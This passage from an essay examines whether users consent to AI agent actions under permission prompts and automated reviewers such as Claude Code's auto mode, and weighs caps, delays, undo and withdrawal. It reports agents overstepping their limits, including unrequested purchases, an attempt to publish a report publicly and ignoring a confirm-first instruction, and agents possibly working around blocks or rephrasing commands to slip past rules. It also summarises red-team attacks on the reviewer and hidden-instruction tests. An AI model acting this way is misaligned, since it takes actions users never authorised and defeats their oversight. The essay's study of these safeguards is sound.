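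The order of the first two groups reverses Anthropic's result, in which the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. The main difference is that Yan's reviewer could only allow an action or send it to the user. It sent all seven overreaching actions to participants, who made the final decisions and approved nearly half. If the reviewer had blocked everything it flagged, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three of the 11 necessary actions, including a $35 ride to the airport.

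Differences between the two studies may explain why Yan's participants refused so much more than Anthropic's testers. Yan's participants saw at most 18 requests, all in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. They were also told that their job was to make decisions. Anthropic's testers had to spot a single shell command in the middle of other work, which is harder than judging a lounge pass. With so few people, the six-point gap between Yan's first two groups could easily be chance, so her study gives no good reason to think that people are better reviewers than software.

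### Letting a second model decide

Anthropic's reviewer goes further than Yan's because it can block actions outright. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) announced the feature as a research preview on 24 March, and Anthropic released it to all Claude Code users in July. On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans, and later versions extended this to interactive sessions on every plan. In October, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow, so people who have never used a coding tool will encounter it too.

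Claude Code lets the agent read files and make most edits inside the project folder without a review, partly because programmers can inspect and reverse those edits afterwards. The reviewer checks most shell commands and network requests. By default, it blocks actions such as sending sensitive data to outside services, running downloaded code, changing live production systems, and irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. The reviewer blocked this and asked the user what to do.

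In its configuration guide, Anthropic distinguishes "soft" denials, which a user can lift by describing the exact action she wants, from "hard" denials, which she can't lift by typing anything in the conversation. The built-in hard denial covers sending private code or secrets outside. To do that, she has to leave automated review or run the command herself. She can also write an "ask" rule that brings up a prompt for a particular kind of command, even when the reviewer would have allowed it.

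The reviewer also enforces limits that the user states in conversation. If she writes "wait until I review before deploying", it blocks deployment until she lifts the restriction, even if the agent thinks she has finished her review. This would have helped the safety researcher whose agent ignored her instruction to confirm before acting. But Anthropic warns that such a limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation to save space. A written "deny" rule stays in force when this happens.

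After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The ordinary prompts return after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Anthropic tells the agent not to work around a block, but a user may not be able to tell whether it has obeyed. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, after which the agent stopped asking and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was respecting the earlier refusals. The study recommends letting users reject a whole approach as well as a single action. Refusing access to a password file, for example, doesn't tell the agent whether it may get the password elsewhere.

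There is some outside evidence that the reviewer works. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, wrote attacks designed to get past it, and their success rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic made improvements. Trajectory Labs tested malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models under automated review. But the same models resisted about 99.9% of such attacks with all permission checks switched off, so that result mostly reflects the models rather than the reviewer. Anthropic commissioned both companies' work, so it isn't the fully independent confirmation Willison wanted.

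### Whether choosing the reviewer is consent to what it allows

There is a good argument that a user who switches on automated review has consented to the actions that follow, even though she never sees most of them. A shop owner who tells a bookkeeper to pay every invoice under €500 has likewise authorized each payment without reading the invoices. Faden and Beauchamp accept that someone can authorize acts through general guidelines. Requiring a separate decision on each action would also bring back the prompts that people answer badly. A programmer who understands the reviewer's limits, keeps backups and turns on automated review may exercise more control over her work than one who clicks "Allow" 50 times.

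But the bookkeeper's authority comes from the owner's instruction, not from the auditor who later checks the payments. The reviewer is more like the auditor, since its job is to decide whether the user has authorized an action. Under Anthropic's rules for the reviewer, anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized until the user says otherwise. Anthropic reported that its reviewer had missed some overreach, which would be impossible if choosing the mode authorized everything the reviewer let through.

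So a user who chooses automated review consents only to the agent acting without stopping to ask. Each action must still be based on the user's instructions. If the designer's agent buys three years of hosting and the reviewer lets the purchase through, she can still object that she only told it to renew, though not that nobody asked her.

Even this narrower consent depends on the user knowing roughly what the reviewer does. Anthropic's list of blocked actions has dozens of entries and changes between versions. Someone who turned the reviewer on in March may be relying on a rather different one in December without having made any new decision about it.

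Consent is harder to find in a default that a user has left alone. Vonk (2026) chose auto mode in June and accepted responsibility for anything that went wrong, but points out in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that a default "also applies to everyone who never thought about it". A one-time notice tells users about the default, but they have probably opened the program to do something else. An untouched setting is similar to the box that JustAnswer had ticked for its customers, in which the Ninth Circuit refused to find agreement.

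Anthropic can reply that every product needs some default and that users hadn't chosen the old one either. Anyone can return to manual approval with a couple of keystrokes, and people who had already picked another mode keep it unless they agree to switch. The old default also seems to have protected most people less well. Faden and Beauchamp ask anyone who relaxes consent rules for the sake of welfare to justify doing so, and Anthropic has at least published evidence for its choice.

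These are good reasons for the default, but they don't make it consent. An email provider can justify a spam filter by showing that it works, without claiming that each user agreed to lose each message. A provider can likewise defend automated review by its results, but it shouldn't cite the untouched setting as proof that a user accepted a particular deletion. The old prompts gave users a chance to object when their instructions were unclear, and the new default takes that away. A few people used that chance well, and they now have to know that they can ask for it back.

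### Spending caps

A spending cap limits the user's permission in advance, so it works even if she never notices a request. If the bank or the provider's software enforces the cap, neither fatigue nor a misleading prompt can raise her loss above it. The cap has to cover total spending as well as each purchase. With only a limit of €100 per purchase, an agent could spend €1,000 in ten purchases that each look permitted.

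A spending cap limits how much the assistant can spend, regardless of whether the user wants the purchase. In Yan's simulation, the only necessary purchase was the $35 ride, while the two unwanted ones cost $12 and $25. Any per-purchase cap high enough for the ride would also have allowed the insurance and the lounge pass. A daily cap of $35 would have blocked both only if the assistant had bought the ride first. If it had bought either of the others first, the cap would have blocked the ride.

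Yan suggests narrower rules based on the recipient, purpose or type of data, as well as the amount. If a user repeatedly approves messages to the same person, for example, the software could propose a rule for her to confirm. Her confirmation matters because a tired user's repeated approvals may not reflect what she wants. Even a well-chosen rule about money won't protect files, private messages or other people.

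### Delays

A delay can help someone who approved in haste, but its effect depends on what happens if she does nothing. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. This spares her a click but treats silence as permission, so it doesn't protect a user who isn't looking at the screen. Heyneman's agent negotiated the Davos sponsorship while he slept, so a one-minute countdown would have run out without his seeing it.

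A waiting period after an explicit "yes" protects the user more. If the software waited until the next morning to permanently delete the designer's folder, she would have time to remember what was in it. But if the card had described her only copies as duplicates, she would have no reason to reconsider unless she opened the folder or a client asked for a file. The software could use the waiting period to show her which files have no other copy.

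Delays can also increase the pressure on a user. If the agent stops halfway through moving her archive and her client needs the files by Friday, an extra day's wait leaves her with less choice. Delays suit actions that nobody needs urgently, which includes most permanent deletions but not booking a hotel room at a price that expires tonight.

### Undo

Being able to undo an action helps most when the user couldn't have understood its consequences beforehand. If an agent moves a designer's folder to a recycle bin for 30 days, she can restore it when she later finds that it held the only copy of her logo. She doesn't have to predict what she will need when she approves the action. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether and how the user can reverse an action, with stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions the user can't reverse.

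Undo limits the harm from a bad approval but doesn't improve the approval. Being able to undo the deletion doesn't make it authorized. Nor does the passing of 30 days if the user never learns that the folder is missing, since people can't accept an act they don't know about. Undo also doesn't protect secrets, because even if a user may be able to delete a message from her client's inbox, she can't make the client forget it.

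A provider could also use a recycle bin as an excuse to ask for approval less often. That would be reasonable for sorting files, but not if the agent could also empty the bin.

### Withdrawal rights

The right to withdraw can mean cancelling a deal or taking back a permission, and the two help with different problems. Consumers in the EU can usually cancel an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason. This would protect someone who misread three years of hosting as three months, even if the card was clear and the seller didn't know about the mistake. Some purchases are excluded, such as hotel bookings for particular dates, and a customer who asked for a service to start at once may have to pay for what she used. The designer couldn't rely on this right because she buys hosting for her business, but a provider or seller could offer her the same terms by contract.

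Being able to revoke a permission helps when the agent no longer needs it. The designer might reasonably give the agent access to her email while it moves her archive, then want to end that access when the move is finished. Knowing she could revoke it would make it easier to agree under a deadline. Revoking access wouldn't change the fact that the agent had pressed her for more than it needed, or take back anything it had already read.

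Software often makes approval hard to withdraw. Of the few research systems in Michael and Roesner's survey that clearly let users change or revoke permissions, two allowed it only between sessions, but a user who sees her agent going wrong mid-session needs to revoke its permission immediately. Two other systems learned general rules from users' answers but gave users no way to prevent or reverse this, so one hurried click could affect many later decisions.

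To use a right to withdraw permission, users also need to remember what they have agreed to. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% of the practitioners who answered the permission questions wanted a lasting record of what their agents had done. A list of active permissions with the date of each would also help. Permissions that expire unless renewed would protect users who never look at the list, but would add another prompt.

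### A separate "yes" for serious actions

Some people who are happy with automated review still want to confirm certain actions themselves. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed engineers at three companies that use automated review. One runs all his coding under it but switches back to manual approval when the agent comments on other teams' work. Another has set automated review not to approve messages to other people. A third checks each step by hand when an agent can change live systems, because "you're still responsible for what happens". Anthropic chose to feature these satisfied customers, but even they kept control where a mistake would be hard to reverse or would affect somebody else.

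A separate confirmation mainly addresses inattention. A prompt that appears twice a week is harder to dismiss by habit than one that appears every few minutes. A separate confirmation also narrows what the user has authorized, much as a power of attorney requires separate initials for a gift and European banks tie a payment code to one amount and payee. But it doesn't make the request easier to understand, since a raw shell command is just as hard to read when the user sees two a week as when she sees 50 a day. It also doesn't help a user whose employer expects her to approve everything.

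The software also has to recognize serious actions. In Claude Code, an "ask" rule for publishing code to a shared project matches a particular form of the command, and Anthropic notes that the agent can write the same command in another form that the rule doesn't match. A rule based on the result, such as "anything that makes this code public", would be closer to what the user means, but a model would have to interpret it and could make mistakes. Users can choose either kind of rule or use both.

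Finally, the list of serious actions has to stay short. Nearly half of Yan's third group chose "ask" for all four categories, and the group still averaged about 11 prompts in 18 actions. At that rate, a confirmation no longer stands out. With a short list, each request can also be much more informative. At the speeds Hossain and colleagues measured, 50 ordinary prompts would take a user nearly 14 minutes. Three prompts that each explained the consequence would take less than two minutes, and she would be much more likely to know what she had agreed to.
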